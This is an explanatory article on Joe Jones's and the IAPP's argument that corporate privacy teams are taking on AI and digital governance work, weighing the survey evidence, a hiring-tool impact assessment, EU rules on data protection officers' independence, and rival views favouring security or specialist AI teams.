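# Joe Jones's argument that privacy teams are becoming AI and digital governance teams

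## Joe Jones, the IAPP and the work of privacy teams

Joe Jones is research and insights director at the IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy and AI governance. He argues that companies are giving their privacy teams responsibility for AI, data ethics, and compliance with cybersecurity and other digital rules. He says these teams are well equipped for this because they already turn complicated law into procedures that engineers and executives can follow.

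Jones set out the argument in *Privacy's Va-Va-Voom Year* (2024), a short article for the technology site InformationWeek, and the IAPP has developed it in a series of team reports. The argument is both that privacy teams' work is moving into AI and digital governance and that it should. Jones writes that governing digital technology takes a village and that the privacy professional will be "a key denizen" of it. This is more modest than saying that privacy teams are in charge, which readers could easily take the argument to mean. The IAPP uses "digital governance" as its umbrella term for the whole job, which covers privacy, AI, cybersecurity compliance, online safety and related matters.

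### What a privacy team does

A privacy team makes sure an organisation handles personal data lawfully. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, such as a home address or a record of a purchase. In a small firm the team may be one lawyer with other duties, while a bank may employ lawyers, engineers and programme managers in several countries. Privacy teams write the notices that tell customers what happens to their data, set internal rules on who may use it and for how long, and answer people who ask to see or delete their records. Jones adds that they also have the less visible task of explaining regulation to engineers, senior executives and marketing staff in terms they can act on.

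Suppose a retailer plans a new customer database. The privacy team first asks whether the company will use the data only to fill orders or also to target advertising. It then checks the legal basis for each use. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, a company needs one of six grounds for using personal data, such as the customer's consent or the need to carry out a contract. Delivering a parcel requires the customer's address but not a profile of their tastes, so the advertising needs its own ground. The team also checks which suppliers will host the data, in which country, and under what contract. Finally, it considers what could go wrong, for example that a purchase history might reveal a pregnancy or an illness, or that a thief could use a list of addresses.

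The team records all this in an impact assessment, a written review of the harm a project could do and how to reduce it, completed before the project starts. As a result, the retailer may drop a field from the database, delete records sooner or let fewer employees see them. The GDPR requires this assessment when a project is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

Much of Jones's case depends on how far this procedure carries over to AI. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Google Join AI Advisory Board to Prep Oversight Teams* explains that a similar assessment could measure how an AI system affects its users or society, for instance whether automated decisions perpetuate discrimination in lending. If the retailer later wants a model to decide, from the same database, which customers may buy on credit, the team's questions about purpose, legal basis and suppliers still apply. But someone must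 also run statistical tests, which the database review did not require, to find out whether the model turns down one group of customers more often than another that is equally able to pay.

### Who does what inside a company

The chief privacy officer (CPO) is the senior executive who leads an organisation's privacy work. The CPO usually has a budget, a staff and a say in what the organisation builds.

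EU data protection law requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer (DPO) as an independent adviser and monitor. Public authorities must have one, and so must companies whose core business involves monitoring people on a large scale or processing large amounts of sensitive data, such as health records. The employer may not tell the DPO how to do this advising and monitoring, dismiss the DPO for doing it, or assign other duties that would create a conflict of interest. If a company gives its privacy team responsibility for AI, a chief privacy officer can take on AI governance and approve systems, but a DPO who decided how the company's AI used personal data would then have to monitor those decisions.

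The chief information security officer (CISO) protects the organisation's systems and data from attack. In the retailer's case, the CISO asks whether an intruder could get into the database, while the CPO asks whether the company should hold the data at all, which can be unlawful even if the database is secure. Both officers work on data breaches and supplier checks, and AI is bringing their jobs closer together. In *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, Great Gu, CISO in China for the consumer health company Haleon, argues that security leaders now have to help turn privacy principles into enforceable controls.

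AI governance here means the policies, roles and checks by which an organisation controls how it builds, buys and uses AI, though the phrase often also refers to laws and treaties. In Gu's experience, it usually begins without a well-designed process, when a commercial team wants to summarise customer feedback or the legal department wants to review contracts faster, and somebody has to ask what data employees will put into the tool. In *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, Houlihan writes that a practical framework should provide at least a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence to support the approval for each use of AI.

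In a large organisation the work spreads much further. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, and colleagues collected public job profiles that called for AI governance work between January and July 2026 and combined them with several years of IAPP surveys. Their *AI Governance Skills Framework* sorts the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance, meaning independent checks that a system does what its makers claim. No single role covers them all. Product, legal, engineering and policy teams each do part of the work, and Casovan warns that without a clear division of duties they repeat or contradict one another's work.

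Online safety covers the rules and work meant to protect users from harmful content and conduct on digital services. At a social network or an online marketplace, this includes removing illegal posts, acting on users' complaints and protecting children, but a manufacturer with no user forum may have almost none of this work. Jones counts safety among the subjects of the newer digital regulations, and his list of European laws includes the Digital Services Act, which imposes such duties on online platforms. Online safety is perhaps the most awkward of the neighboring fields to combine with privacy, because checking a user's age or scanning messages for abuse means collecting or inspecting more personal data.

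Some senior privacy staff have several of these subjects in their job titles. Kris Klein, the IAPP's country leader for Canada, reports in *The privacy umbrella is growing* that most of those at an IAPP leadership retreat had an "and" after their chief privacy officer title. Retreat attendees are not a random sample of the profession, but the pattern is easy to find among prominent companies. In 2023, for example, eBay's Anna Zeiter was both chief privacy officer and associate general counsel for "Privacy, Data & AI".

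### The IAPP and its widening remit

The IAPP began in 2000 as a not-for-profit association and for most of its history was called the International Association of Privacy Professionals. According to its *About* page, it now serves more than 100,000 professionals, has members in 155 countries and has awarded 100,000 certifications. It calls itself policy neutral, so its news site publishes opinion pieces from a range of viewpoints. It is not neutral about the standing of the profession, however, because its mission is to "define, promote and improve" the profession.

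The IAPP earns its money from membership, training, certification and events. The tax filings gathered in ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals* show revenue of $71.3 million in 2024. About 89% came from program services, the US tax form's term for activities that further an organisation's mission, and none came from donations. Program service income rose from $27.6 million in 2017, the year before the GDPR took effect, to $49.1 million in 2019, the year after. The obvious explanation is that the law sent companies looking for trained privacy staff, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Program service income also grew from $53.6 million in 2022 to $63.7 million in 2024, but it is harder to tell whether AI has had a similar effect because the published totals do not separate AI products from the rest.

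When Jones joined in January 2023, the IAPP still described its purpose as improving the privacy profession alone. Its announcements kept that wording into 2024, but its activities widened within months of his arrival. The IAPP told members by letter that its board had voted unanimously to create an AI Governance Center, which opened on 10 May 2023. J. Trevor Hughes, the association's president and chief executive, argued in the launch announcement (IAPP, 2023) that privacy professionals had transferable experience and were well suited to managing the risks of AI. The argument now associated with Jones was therefore already the IAPP's position nine months before his article appeared, and he has been one of its main exponents rather than its sole originator.

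In an interview for Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on 'upskilling' for AI governance* (2023), Hughes acknowledged that privacy staff had not traditionally dealt with algorithmic bias, fairness and discriminatory outcomes, and would need to learn about them. This weakens any claim that privacy teams are already prepared for AI, and it also means there is a market for training them.

The course followed on 2 October 2023. The IAPP's *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (2023) names the early backers, which included Google, Microsoft, Pfizer and Vodafone and together promised to train more than 1,000 employees. On 5 March 2024, the IAPP (2024) announced an exam for a new credential, Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). The exam went on sale on 2 April, at $649 for members and $799 for non-members. By the announcement, more than 4,000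 people had signed up for the training. The credential was open to people from any profession, although the first chance to take the exam in person was at the IAPP's own Global Privacy Summit.

On 23 September 2024 the IAPP dropped its long name, keeping only the initials, and rewrote its mission to cover "privacy, AI governance and digital responsibility" (IAPP, 2024). Digital responsibility is its name for the wider professional field, which also includes cybersecurity law. On the same day it opened a Cybersecurity Law Center under Jim Dempsey, a specialist in that law. The IAPP explained its expansion by citing its own research on companies, the *Organizational Digital Governance Report*, published shortly before, and the "digital entropy" described there. This is its term for the disorder that arises when technology and overlapping rules outpace an organisation's structures. By October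 2026 the IAPP had expanded further, assembling an AI in Legal Services Advisory Board to support a new Legal AI Initiative.

The IAPP gains if privacy staff take on AI work. A privacy lawyer with new AI duties is likely to buy a second certificate, the IAPP's *AI Governance* textbook at $95, and a conference ticket. Jones leads the association's research team. This is a good reason to check who answered the surveys, how the IAPP worded the questions, and whether anyone without a stake has found the same, but it does not refute the argument. An association whose members' jobs were really changing would have widened its remit in much the same way, and would have been among the first to notice the change.

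ISACA, an association with roots in auditing computer systems, has a similar interest. It is adding its own governance-focused AI credential, as Maundrill (2026) reports in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*. If ISACA had published a survey showing that AI governance belonged with auditors, that survey would deserve the same scrutiny.

### Jones's career and the authorship of the argument

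Jones studied law at Oxford and practised at Covington & Burling, a US law firm, in its London and Brussels offices. In AdExchanger's *Noodling The Nuances Of Consent With The IAPP's New Research Director*, he recalls working mainly on intellectual property in 2018, when clients began to ask about a new law called the GDPR. His own career fits a pattern he describes in his article, which points to the many privacy professionals who came from other fields, especially intellectual property, as a sign that they adapt well.

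He then spent three years in the UK government. He was deputy head of digital trade policy at the Department for International Trade. Bruegel's *Joe Jones* records that he afterwards led the team responsible for data adequacy. An adequacy decision is a finding that another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without extra safeguards. His last government post was deputy director for international data transfers at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The department's register of outside appointments shows that he left on 31 December 2022 and took up the IAPP post the next day, with unconditional approval. He still held it in September 2026.

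Jones has worked in law, diplomacy and research. His biography on the IAPP's *Joe Jones* page does not mention him running a privacy team inside a company, so his account of what such teams do presumably draws on the IAPP's surveys and his dealings with its members.

The InformationWeek article carries only Jones's byline and is the clearest statement of the argument in his own voice. It is a three-minute read by the site's estimate and relies on IAPP survey figures. Much of his other writing listed by the IAPP is on a different subject, such as several pieces from 2023 on data flows between Europe, Britain and the United States.

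Teams produced the longer texts. The IAPP lists Jones as a contributor to the *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* and the *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, among others, but does not show which parts he wrote. More recently, he and his colleague Saz Kanthasamy were jointly credited with the *RegTech Report 2026*, a study of the software that companies buy to help them comply with digital rules. The IAPP does not list the first *Organizational Digital Governance Report*, from 2024, among his contributions, though it is the source of "digital entropy" and much else in the argument. He did present its findings in October 2024 on the podcast She Said Privacy/He Said Security (2024). It is safest to credit the report's claims to the IAPP and describe Jones as their advocate.

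## Jones's case for building on privacy teams

Jones's article of 16 February 2024 is mainly an argument about scarce resources, and it begins with the law. Jones writes that privacy staff have long worked out how privacy law applies to new technology, but that legislators are now adding digital rules on safety, competition, accessibility, discrimination and proprietary rights. In the European Union, his example, a company may face the GDPR, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act on competition, the Data Governance Act on data sharing, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and the then forthcoming AI Act. These laws overlap. The IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024) points out that EU competition law and privacy law apply to the same practices in online advertising. A company that satisfies one may therefore still break the other.

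Jones expects boards to pay close attention to all this but to have limited time and money, so he thinks many will look for current employees who have done similar work. He suggests privacy staff. In the IAPP's 2023 survey, 86% of them regularly worked with three or more other teams. He thinks they can already apply their skills in writing policies, assessing impacts and explaining regulation to other digital fields, above all to complying with AI rules.

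He added a commercial reason in his podcast interview, published by the consultancy Red Clover Advisors. Executives want more data and want to know more about the data they have. Privacy staff, whom colleagues used to regard as a "department of no", know where the data came from, how the company collected it and what it does with it. A team choosing training data for an AI model needs the same information.

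Reusing a team saves money only if its skills fit the new work and it has time to do it. A company could save money just as well by giving AI work to its security or audit staff, so the case for privacy teams depends on how well their skills fit. Jones supports this with survey figures but does not compare privacy staff with others. His conclusion is correspondingly limited, since he says that the work takes a village and that there is "much more" to digital governance than privacy.

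### Where the figures come from

According to Jones, more than 50% of respondents designing AI governance are building it on privacy programmes, and more than 40% use existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. Both figures come from the IAPP's *Privacy and AI Governance Report* (2023), produced with FTI Consulting. The researchers interviewed organisations in six industries and ran workshops and survey sessions with 120 privacy leaders at an IAPP retreat in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. These privacy leaders would naturally know most about the AI projects that had passed through a privacy team.

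Jones's description of the 40% figure also differs slightly from other accounts. The IAPP's *Report on responsible AI and privacy governance* (2023), a web conference on the findings, described organisations that "build algorithmic impact assessments on top of" their privacy assessments. CPO Magazine's *IAPP Report* adds that the 40% was a share of the organisations already working on AI governance. Building on an assessment means adding new questions, but Jones's wording could suggest that the old ones are enough.

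His third figure, that 63% of organisations have given their privacy functions AI governance tasks, comes from the IAPP's 2023 governance survey. Jones leaves out that only 16% of organisations had made the privacy function the lead, which the IAPP (2024) reported alongside the 63%. On those numbers, about one in four of the privacy teams with AI duties led the work. A month earlier, the IAPP (2023) had put the share of privacy functions with AI duties at 57%, and it did not explain the difference in either document. Both figures support the claim that AI governance work is moving to privacy teams, but neither shows that those teams lead it.

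Jones also writes that 60% of organisations have an AI governance function or will probably set one up within a year. The survey asked about a *dedicated* function, which could sit inside or outside the privacy team, so the figure shows demand for AI governance but not who will do it. LaLonde and Kanthasamy, in *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, the IAPP's main account of these results, accept that the two fields share skills but call for AI governance to become a profession in its own right. They report that 31% of respondents cited a complete lack of qualified AI governance staff as a challenge, so many companies evidently did not think their privacy teams already had the people they needed.

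Finally, Jones cites hiring as proof that companies need more privacy professionals, noting that 33% of organisations had enlarged their privacy teams in the past year. In the same survey, however, the IAPP (2023) found that 53% of teams had stayed the same size and 14% had shrunk, while 63% of respondents said their organisation was not recruiting, so most of the teams Jones expected to help with AI were not getting extra people.

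### An impact assessment for a hiring tool

Suppose a company wants to buy an AI tool that reads CVs, scores every applicant and sends recruiters the top fifth. The tool evaluates people and could keep them from getting a job, so the GDPR would almost certainly require an impact assessment. The privacy team could complete much of the assessment by asking its usual questions.

| Question about the hiring tool | Does privacy practice already ask it? |
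|---|---|
| Which applicant data does the tool use, and does it need all of it? | Yes |
| What is the legal ground, and what will the company tell applicants? | Yes |
| Will the supplier keep the CVs or train its own models on them? | Yes |
| Does a person make the final decision, and can an applicant contest it? | Yes, especially where a machine would decide alone |
| Can the company explain a score to the applicant? | Yes, but the answer depends on engineers |
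| Does the tool reject one group more often than another? | As a possible harm, but usually without a statistical test |
| Does a high score predict good work in the job? | Rarely |
| Will the scores remain reliable after the supplier updates the model? | Rarely |

Privacy law gives the team a start even on the harder questions. The IAPP notes that fairness and explainability are requirements of privacy regulation as well as principles of responsible AI. A privacy lawyer therefore knows to ask whether the scoring is fair, but answering that takes measurement. Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply, and the tool picks 90 of the men and 30 of the women. It has selected 22.5% of the men and 15% of the women, so a woman's chance was two thirds of a man's. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four fifths counts as evidence of adverse impact. Somebody then has to find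 out why the gap exists. If the tool marks down career breaks, for example, the company needs to know whether people with unbroken careers do the job better. This work needs a statistician, an employment lawyer and perhaps an occupational psychologist.

The test also goes against a privacy team's habit of telling colleagues to collect as little data as possible, because the company must know each applicant's sex and, for a fuller test, their ethnicity. CPO Magazine reports that the privacy staff in the 2023 study were already unsure how data minimisation, and the rule that a company must specify what it will use data for, would apply to AI. A team that applied its usual rules too strictly could prevent the company from discovering that its tool discriminates. A more flexible team would know how to collect the sensitive answers separately, keep recruiters from seeing them and delete them after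 the test.

Organisations also have to decide which tools to assess, and only 30% of those in that study had a formal process for doing so. Under some of these processes, organisations assessed any AI system that used personal data. That rule would cover the CV tool, but it could miss a tool that writes job advertisements without using anyone's data, even though an advertisement's wording can put off older applicants.

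The example supports Jones's modest claim. A privacy team can open the file, ask roughly half the questions and bring in people who can answer the rest. Companies seem to need this coordination, since 80% of respondents in the study said high-level declarations on responsible AI had not yet become requirements developers could easily understand. Jones counts translating principles into requirements among the skills privacy staff can bring to AI.

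### Digital entropy and the three models

In September 2024 the IAPP turned from the skills of privacy staff to the structure of companies. Its researchers had interviewed more than 20 senior leaders about how their organisations handled digital rules, and the IAPP (2024) described the organisations' efforts as a response to "digital entropy". On the podcast Jones explained that "entropy" comes from physics, where he said disorder is irreversible, but he thinks that people in companies can restore order. The comparison is loose but useful, because even in physics outside work can make part of a system more orderly.

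The IAPP grades companies' responses by three models, which Kanthasamy defines in *The increasing need to address digital governance*. The hiring tool shows how the models differ in practice.

In an *analog* model, a company governs each field separately, with no common approach. Managers add new work to an existing team's duties, giving some cybersecurity compliance to the privacy team, for example, and some AI work to the security team. Privacy staff would assess the hiring tool's use of data, security staff would send the supplier a questionnaire, and an employment lawyer might check for discrimination, but nobody would have to combine their findings.

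An *augmented* model keeps the teams separate but connects them through shared processes and committees, within a defined approach to digital governance. All three reviewers would now discuss the tool at the same meeting. The weakness is the number of meetings. One company told the IAPP that it was suffering "death by committee", and Jones was surprised by how many ad hoc committees companies had created.

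An *aligned* model brings these processes into a single structure, possibly under one executive, such as a chief digital governance officer. The recruitment department would fill in one form, and one office would be accountable for the decision. Jones said in 2024 that very few companies had got this far and that the vast majority were still analog. But in survey results the IAPP (2025) published a year later, only 35% of respondents placed their organisation in the analog group.

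None of the models requires privacy staff to lead. A security chief could run an aligned office just as a chief privacy officer could. Jones connects the models to privacy teams through the "ampersand phenomenon", his term for companies adding a second field to an executive's title, so that a chief privacy officer becomes chief privacy *and* something else. He told the podcast that 69% of chief privacy officers had decision-making authority over AI governance. The IAPP's published finding was that 69% had acquired "additional responsibility" for it, which is a weaker claim because an executive can be responsible for reviewing the hiring tool without having the power to stop the purchase.

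### What Jones predicts and recommends

Most of this is description, and Jones has warned against reading it as anything more. When the podcast's hosts asked how companies could use the 2024 report to improve, he said anyone looking to it for solutions should "pause". He said companies knew their arrangements were imperfect and expected the next ones to be imperfect too.

Jones's main prediction, made in the February article, is that many organisations will reuse the expertise they have. On the podcast he added that companies will train existing staff because people who understand AI, privacy, cybersecurity, content moderation and e-commerce are extremely rare and expensive. He also expected executives' titles to keep changing over the following two to five years.

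The *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, whose executive summary Kanthasamy and two colleagues signed, gives a more specific forecast in its body. The IAPP thinks it unlikely that organisations will create a stand-alone function for each new technology, such as quantum computing or neurotechnology, which reads or influences activity in the brain. They may instead develop their existing structures into a streamlined form of digital governance. The logic is the same as Jones's, since creating a department for each new technology would soon leave a company with a great many. But AI does not fit this forecast well, because many organisations responded to it by setting up AI governance functions, as the report acknowledges. The forecast concerns technologies that come after AI, and companies have not yet met one on that scale that would test it.

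Jones's recommendations are much more modest than his predictions. He urges companies to invest in governance and empower the people who do the work, and advises them to look beyond the organisation chart to how well staff in different teams cooperate. He does not tell them to put the chief privacy officer in charge of AI, nor does he tell every company to adopt the aligned model. Kanthasamy says that the right goal depends on the type of organisation, what its leaders want and what its competitors are doing. The IAPP has been more insistent than its researchers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Technology Causes “Digital Entropy” as Firms Struggle With Governance* reports that the association called on organisations to update their structures, and Hughes said they must now prioritise appointing leaders for the task.

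### From privacy staff to digital governance professionals

Jones returned to privacy's special role in November 2024, in his foreword to the *Privacy Governance Report 2024*. He borrowed an image from Seamus Heaney's poem "Scaffolding", in which masons test their scaffolding carefully before they build a wall. Jones argues that privacy has spent decades becoming a profession, with an accepted body of knowledge, training, credentials and a community of practitioners, and that this can now serve as scaffolding for digital governance. Heaney's builders take the scaffolding down once the wall is finished, but Jones does not pursue that part of the image. The foreword shifts the emphasis from what privacy staff can do, the subject of the February article, to the institutions that trained them, including the IAPP.

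In the foreword, Jones cites as evidence the finding that nine in ten respondents were at least somewhat confident in their organisation's privacy governance. But only 21% were totally confident that their organisation complied with privacy law, and these were mostly people judging work close to their own. Their confidence is weak evidence of how well the same methods would work for AI or content moderation.

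Writing for the IAPP about digital risk in 2025, Jones noted that 81% of privacy professionals had received additional duties, and that the growing volume and variety of their work "poses challenges and even risks", which flat budgets make worse. The median privacy budget had been $375,000 for three years running. The average organisation was also handling nearly 5,000 privacy requests, reviews and complaints a year, enough to occupy seven full-time employees if each item took two and a half hours. The IAPP warned that adding duties without adding skills or staff could lead to burnout, missed targets and poorer work. This seriously limits Jones's original argument, because a company that gives AI work to an overloaded privacy team may save a salary but get a worse review of its hiring tool.

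By the end of that year, privacy was no longer central to the argument. In *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) write that it is no longer sufficient to view digital governance in the "siloed context of privacy", and they present governance as a way to speed up innovation. Jones had made a similar point with Evi Fuelle of the AI governance company Credo AI in the foreword to the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. The foreword uses privacy as a precedent but no longer focuses on the privacy team. Building privacy into products from the start had let businesses act faster, they argued, and building in responsible AI would do the same.

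The 2026 reports go further. In September, Kanthasamy and Jones described privacy as one of several converging fields in which regulators expect companies to use data and audit trails to prove compliance. They observed that companies often buy separate software for each field, so their tools still reflect the old divisions between teams. That is hard to reconcile with LaLonde's (2026) earlier claim, in *Digital governance in 2026*, that the silos between these fields had "effectively collapsed".

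In October, LaLonde and Jones (2026) argued in *Digital Risk Report 2026*, which addresses "digital governance professionals", that companies can no longer manage digital risk as a standalone function focused mainly on compliance. They want people who can work across fields, but they do not single out privacy staff. They are also less sure of support from company leaders than Jones was in February 2024, when he predicted that governance would dominate the attention of boards. The 2026 report describes digital risk rising to board level, but it also finds organisations giving governance and compliance a lower priority, probably in part because they fear being left behind.

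The change could be read as a success for the original argument, because privacy staff are now so mixed into the wider field that they need no separate mention. It also fits an association that now sells membership and training to people who have never worked in privacy, and whose AI Governance Center, under Casovan, defines AI governance roles in their own right. Either way, Jones argued most clearly in his 2024 writing that privacy teams in particular are the ones to build on.

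## Other views on who should govern AI in an organisation

Trade journalists who covered the IAPP's September 2024 report on digital governance mostly repeated its figures and a statement from Hughes. Infosecurity Magazine cautioned that privacy and security teams may be working outside their expertise. Tom Quinn wrote almost the same sentence in *Complex Tech Rules Fuel 'Digital Entropy' for Businesses*, for the technology site DIGIT, so the two may have drawn on the same press material. Neither explained which tasks fell outside the teams' expertise, and neither mentioned Joe Jones.

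Red Clover Advisors, a consultancy, was more enthusiastic about the report than Jones had been on its podcast. Its summary of the episode stresses the importance of moving towards the aligned model and empowering privacy teams. Bloomberg Government's *AI Boom Compels Corporate Privacy Chiefs to Reinvent Themselves* (2026) later described privacy executives moving into AI governance, data security and children's online safety. This supports the claim that privacy teams are taking on more of this work, but it isn't evidence that they should.

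No one seems to have rebutted Jones's argument by name. The writers below discuss the same question, several of them on the IAPP's own site, but they are not replying to him.

### Privacy staff at the centre

In an article for the IAPP, Azelya Tanriverdi, director of data privacy at Fitch Ratings, calls privacy staff "natural leaders" in AI governance, perhaps the boldest claim made for them. Tanriverdi has never used the programming language Python and began reviewing AI projects by looking up the terms. Most of the work was finding out why a model existed, what data it used, how its output affected people and what would happen if it failed, which had little to do with algorithms. Privacy staff have long asked such questions about software they could not have built.

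Fiona Chan, in *AI Governance Is Not a One-Person Job*, adds a legal reason for privacy to lead if one function has to. Chan argues that governments regulate AI mostly through privacy law, and that even the EU's AI Act leaves questions about personal data to the GDPR. Chan complains that companies instead tend to hire from data governance, whose staff catalogue data and track its quality and origin but have less training in regulation. The legal argument is stronger for a tool that scores job applicants than for one that inspects factory welds, which could be dangerous without using personal data.

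Tanriverdi concedes that somebody must check the fairness measurements and watch for model drift, the loss of accuracy that can occur as the world changes after a model is trained. "It might not be you," Tanriverdi tells privacy colleagues, whose job is to make sure that someone accountable provides the answers. Privacy teams can lead by coordinating in this way only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one. If an engineer reports that a hiring tool passed its fairness test, for example, the privacy lawyer still has to know to ask which groups the engineer compared, and by what measure.

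### A larger role for security leaders

Gu, the security chief at Haleon in China, argues that most organisations already know the privacy principles and have more trouble enforcing them. A company may tell employees in a written policy not to upload sensitive data to unauthorised AI tools, for example, but the policy does little unless somebody can detect the uploads.

His examples show why enforcement often falls to security and technology staff. An AI assistant that searches company files could give an employee information from a document the employee has no right to open. The privacy team can forbid this, but the people who control file access have to make the assistant comply. A company may also approve an assistant for general office work but not for health information or performance reviews, and that limit has to be in the system's settings as well as the approval form. Technical staff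 may regard records of what employees typed and what the assistant answered as ordinary logs, but these records can contain customers' complaints, trade secrets or a guess about somebody's health. Security teams help decide how long to keep them and which administrators can read them.

Gu is the clearest advocate here of a larger role for security, but he does not ask for sole control and rejects the idea that the CISO should take over privacy. He wants privacy staff to define the company's obligations, its expectations of fairness and how much risk it will accept, and security staff to make those decisions work. The IAPP has given both professions a platform. *AI Governance and Compliance* (2025), a session at its Boston conference that September, presented AI governance as a new mandate for security leaders. Two months later in Brussels, its *AI Demands a New Risk Architecture* (2025) promised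 to explain why privacy "must orchestrate" the work.

Vladan Rámiš and František Nonnemann, of a Czech data protection association, give a good reason not to leave AI governance to security teams. In *AI Officer and DPO* (2026), published by the European Federation of Data Protection Officers, they point out that conventional risk management, including cybersecurity, measures harm to the organisation. The GDPR and the AI Act, by contrast, primarily address harm to individuals. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects twenty disabled applicants, the harm to them is serious, but the employer may lose very little and the security department will not flag a problem.

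### Shared governance

Amy Worley of the consultancy BRG thinks the problem is the division between privacy, cybersecurity and AI governance departments. In *How AI Relates to Privacy*, a conversation with the law scholar Daniel Solove (2026), Worley said that all three work with the same stream of data but each has its own vocabulary. A good privacy impact assessment, for example, contains a large section on security, but many privacy staff write only that the measures are adequate. Worley wants companies to talk to executives about data risk in a single language, and expects AI agents, which can carry out tasks across several systems, to force the departments together.

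Kate Jones, chief executive of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the main UK digital regulators, made a similar case at an IAPP conference in London. In *The AI transition* (2025), she said that AI raises questions of equality, online safety, consumer protection and competition as well as privacy. She gave the example of children online. Ofcom, the communications regulator, was putting new safety rules into effect while the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, was investigating how TikTok and other platforms used children's data. A platform has to satisfy both regulators, so safety and privacy teams working separately could easily give it incompatible advice.

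Both speakers still give privacy staff a special role. Worley thinks they are unusually good at tracing data through an organisation, and advises companies that are weak at monitoring AI to learn from people who run good privacy programmes. Kate Jones wants them to be the "mortar" in a wall of shared responsibility. She argues that they know how to prepare assessments across an organisation, and that more of the forum's projects involve the privacy regulator than any other regulator. Her view is close to Joe Jones's "village", but gives the privacy team a clearer job. However, Kate Jones was addressing a privacy audience, and her count of projects measures how often privacy questions arise, not how well privacy staff would handle questions about competition or discrimination.

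Sharing responsibility for AI can leave nobody responsible. Chan's *AI Governance Is the Stress Test for Your Operating Model* describes a company whose human resources platform offered new AI features. The internal platform team submitted two uses for review, and both were manageable with the right controls. The business then acted as if the reviewers had approved the supplier's AI features in general. The supplier, an outside contractor and the business team all had influence over the platform, but none of them was clearly responsible for deciding what it did next. This is a single anecdote, but the same failure is easy to imagine in any company where each department checks only its own part.

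### The independence of data protection officers

The case for caution about DPOs is narrower than the other positions and rests on binding law. Article 39 of the GDPR requires a DPO, at a minimum, to advise the organisation and its employees on their obligations, monitor compliance, advise on impact assessments when asked, cooperate with the regulator and act as the regulator's contact. Article 38(6) lets the DPO take on other work if the organisation ensures that it does "not result in a conflict of interests", but the GDPR does not define such a conflict.

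The leading ruling is *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). X-FAB, a German company, had appointed the chair of its works council, which represents staff, as its DPO. It removed him as DPO in 2017 at the request of Thuringia's data protection authority, and argued that the two posts were incompatible. He sued and won in two German courts. On a further appeal, the Federal Labour Court asked the CJEU what counted as a conflict of interest.

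The CJEU found that a DPO may have other duties, but not ones that would lead the DPO to determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the DPO must review those independently. National courts must judge each case on its circumstances, including the organisation's structure and policies. The CJEU did not decide whether this employee had a conflict of interest.

Under this test, the DPO of a company buying a CV-scoring tool can warn that it collects too much data, recommend a check for bias and later find out whether anyone did it. A DPO who chooses the tool, or decides which applicant data it will analyse, probably fails the test. A seat on an AI committee is harder to assess, because advising the committee seems acceptable but voting on whether to use the tool might not be.

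The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) takes a strict view of conflicts of interest in *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025). Its guidance does not bind companies, because it oversees the EU's own institutions, which follow a separate but similar regulation. The EDPS says the job of data protection officer (DPO) typically conflicts with the jobs of senior managers and of middle managers with operational control over data, for instance in compliance or IT. It also says an institution cannot delegate responsibility for compliance to the DPO, because that would give the DPO authority over why and how the institution uses data. The EDPS recommends appointing a deputy who can step in when the DPO has a conflict.

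According to the law firm Matheson, Belgium's regulator fined a company €50,000 in 2020 and treated the company's lack of a conflict-of-interest policy as an aggravating factor.

The law firm CMS considers privacy professionals more generally, including DPOs. It sees much the same advantages as Jones in giving them AI work, but raises concerns about their existing workload, limited knowledge of AI and possible conflicts of interest. Its example of a conflict is between collecting as little data as possible and using a large dataset to make an AI system more trustworthy. This differs from the problem in the X-FAB case because a company has to balance those two aims whoever is in charge, even if it assigns them to different people. CMS recommends training and clearly defined roles, and concludes that privacy professionals can play a valuable part.

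Rámiš and Nonnemann view DPOs more favourably, though they accept the legal rule. They distinguish an "AI evangelist", who promotes AI and coordinates its introduction, from an AI governance officer, who checks that the organisation uses it lawfully and responsibly. They argue that nobody should do both jobs, but that the DPO is the "natural candidate" for the second because a DPO already has access to senior management, knows how data moves through the organisation and has legal protection against interference. They add that most organisations cannot afford a full-time governance officer.

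Rámiš and Nonnemann's proposal is sensible if the data protection officer (DPO) advises and inspects, but it becomes risky where they suggest that the DPO could take responsibility for *ensuring* compliance with the AI Act. When an AI system uses personal data, ensuring compliance may mean deciding which records go into it and how long they stay there. A DPO is supposed to review decisions like these. A company could avoid having the DPO review their own decisions by making a business executive responsible and having the DPO check the executive's work.

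### A specialist AI governance function

In *The Case for Treating AI Governance as a Standalone Imperative*, SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich (2026) argue that companies that use AI heavily need a dedicated AI governance team. Anthony SchianodiCola advises on governance at Credo AI, and May Sethaphanich is a lawyer working on AI governance and privacy at McDonald's. They observe that privacy teams usually oversee data flows and security teams oversee software, whereas AI governance has to examine each use of AI as a whole, including its business purpose, model and training data. A language model that is harmless when summarising a meeting may be harmful when ranking job applicants.

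They also think the usual work of privacy and security teams doesn't cover some risks, such as harmful bias, decisions that nobody can explain, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They expect these risks to grow as companies use systems in which several AI agents work together. They describe three stages in which existing teams first add AI to their duties, then form working groups, and finally hand the work to a central team of AI risk specialists with a "quarterback" who has an overview of all the work. Credo AI sells AI governance software, and the article recommends such software for the last stage, so SchianodiCola's employer has a commercial interest in the conclusion, much as the IAPP has in Jones's.

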